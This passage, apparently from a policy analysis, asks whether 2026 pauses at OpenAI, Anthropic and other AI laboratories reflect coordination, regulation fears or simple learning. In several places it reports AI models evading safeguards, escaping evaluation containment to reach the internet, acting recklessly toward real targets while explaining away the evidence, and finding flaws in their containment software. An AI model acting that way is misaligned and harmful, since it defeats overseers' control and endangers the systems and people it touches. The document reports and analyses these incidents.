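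By the end of the day, each of the four knew that the others had publicly favoured slowing down, and knew that the others knew it. If doubt about each other's positions had been the only obstacle, a joint halt should have become much easier, but none followed. OpenAI's pause later that month came after one of its models had evaded safeguards, and Google released a stronger model in mid-November. Anthropic announced its delay 11 weeks after the endorsements.

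One explanation is that the four had endorsed slowing down but not any specific action. Berkowitz points out that they still had to agree on what "slow" meant and then carry it out. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Another explanation is that no Chinese laboratory had joined the endorsements. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. In the many-actor model, the absence of a large actor raises the threshold for everyone else.

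The result also fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a laboratory loses nothing by agreeing to stop and still does better by continuing. Google's release does not show which game the laboratories were playing, because a laboratory in an assurance game would also have released its model if it doubted that the others would stop.

### Did the laboratories respond to one another?

In their August posts, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a rival's halt as a reason for its own, though they certainly responded to each other's disclosures. Anthropic credits OpenAI with prompting its review and thanks it for details used to build new tests. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and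 the test results for Astra.

The timing of OpenAI's pause also implies that it was not waiting for other laboratories to join it, since its main rival was publicly taking the opposite position. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that on 14 August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic added that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards. OpenAI announced its training pause four days later, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

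OpenAI's risk policy may explain its pause better. On 7 August, OpenAI said that its tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the policy required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This resembles an upper dominance region, in which a laboratory halts whatever the others do. The evidence is limited, because the pause was partial and OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the policy.

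The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, since Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. But Anthropic's pause could not have encouraged OpenAI's, because Anthropic had not yet announced it. The first attempt to use one company's pause to obtain another came from outside the industry, when Casar asked on 2 September whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs, as OpenAI had, until an independent review was complete.

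The companies say that stopping alone puts them at a disadvantage. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said in November that its September pause had hurt it competitively, and it asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial when leading American labs are often only a few months apart. These statements support the model's assumption that an actor loses by stopping alone, but both companies were also asking for rules that would bind their competitors.

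Anthropic's November delay fits none of the three predictions well. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. No disclosure of a new danger preceded it, and it came about two weeks after Google moved ahead. Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own call for limits later the same day, but it did not include a matching delay.

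### Other explanations

A shared supplier accounts for some of the pattern. All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, and The Philadelphia Inquirer links the first three to the company Irregular. Meta also blamed a mistake by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Several breaches with one cause are weaker evidence of danger than the same number of unrelated breaches. A shared supplier would also explain why Anthropic halted external evaluations first.

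The supplier's mistake explains how Anthropic's models reached the internet but not what they did there. Anthropic at first considered the breaches closer to operational failures, but after further study it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. OpenAI's agents started without an open connection and found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. A supplier's mistake can't explain the training pauses at OpenAI either.

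Fear of regulation explains the public statements better than the halts. The endorsements of 12 September came less than two months before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. This motive cannot explain pauses that the companies kept private in the spring. Fear of regulation is also compatible with the model, because laboratories have less reason to hold out if a government might punish the last ones still training.

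The timing of public offerings is a less useful explanation of the pauses. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares in August. A company in that position might pause to avoid a scandal, or hurry to show investors a better product. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which suggests that safety concerns delayed the offering, not that the offering prompted the pause.

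Keeping staff may have mattered more. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. If he is right, a laboratory that halts while others continue keeps some employees it would otherwise lose. In the earlier examples, such a laboratory lost employees to rivals, so those examples may overstate the disadvantage of halting alone.

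Simple learning explains the most. Each company discovered that its models were more dangerous or less well contained than it had believed, and paused the affected work until it had repaired the safeguards. This accounts for the quiet halts in the spring and most of those after July. It also accounts for Anthropic's reaction to OpenAI's disclosure, since evidence about one laboratory's models is evidence about similar models elsewhere.

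If coordination had driven the pauses, managers would have known about a danger for some time, considered halting but continued, and then halted when they learned from its publication that their rivals knew about it too. No company has described such a sequence. OpenAI's late-May warning comes closest, but the leaders who later halted the work did not understand the warning until July.

### Why these cases do not locate a threshold

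No halt in 2026 included all the laboratories, since Google was still releasing stronger models in November. At most, the pauses match the model's outcome below the threshold, where a small share of actors halt because their own signals are unusually alarming. But actors in the model either halt or continue, while OpenAI and Anthropic paused particular tests and training runs and restarted most of them within weeks.

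The cases are also closer to one chain of events than to five or six separate trials. Hugging Face's discovery helped OpenAI understand its own logs, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic urged others to follow, but nobody measured the danger at any point.

Even a complete halt straight after a disclosure would not have identified the threshold, the danger level above which a halt succeeds. Suppose that halting costs 0.7, private signals have an error of 0.5 and the danger level is 0.68. Without a public report, the threshold is 0.70 and the halt fails. A report with an error of 1 and a reading of 1 lowers the threshold to 0.66, so the halt succeeds. It would also succeed without a report if the danger rose to 0.72. An outside observer who saw a more dangerous model, a published incident and a halt in the same month could not tell whether the threshold had fallen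 or the danger had risen past it.
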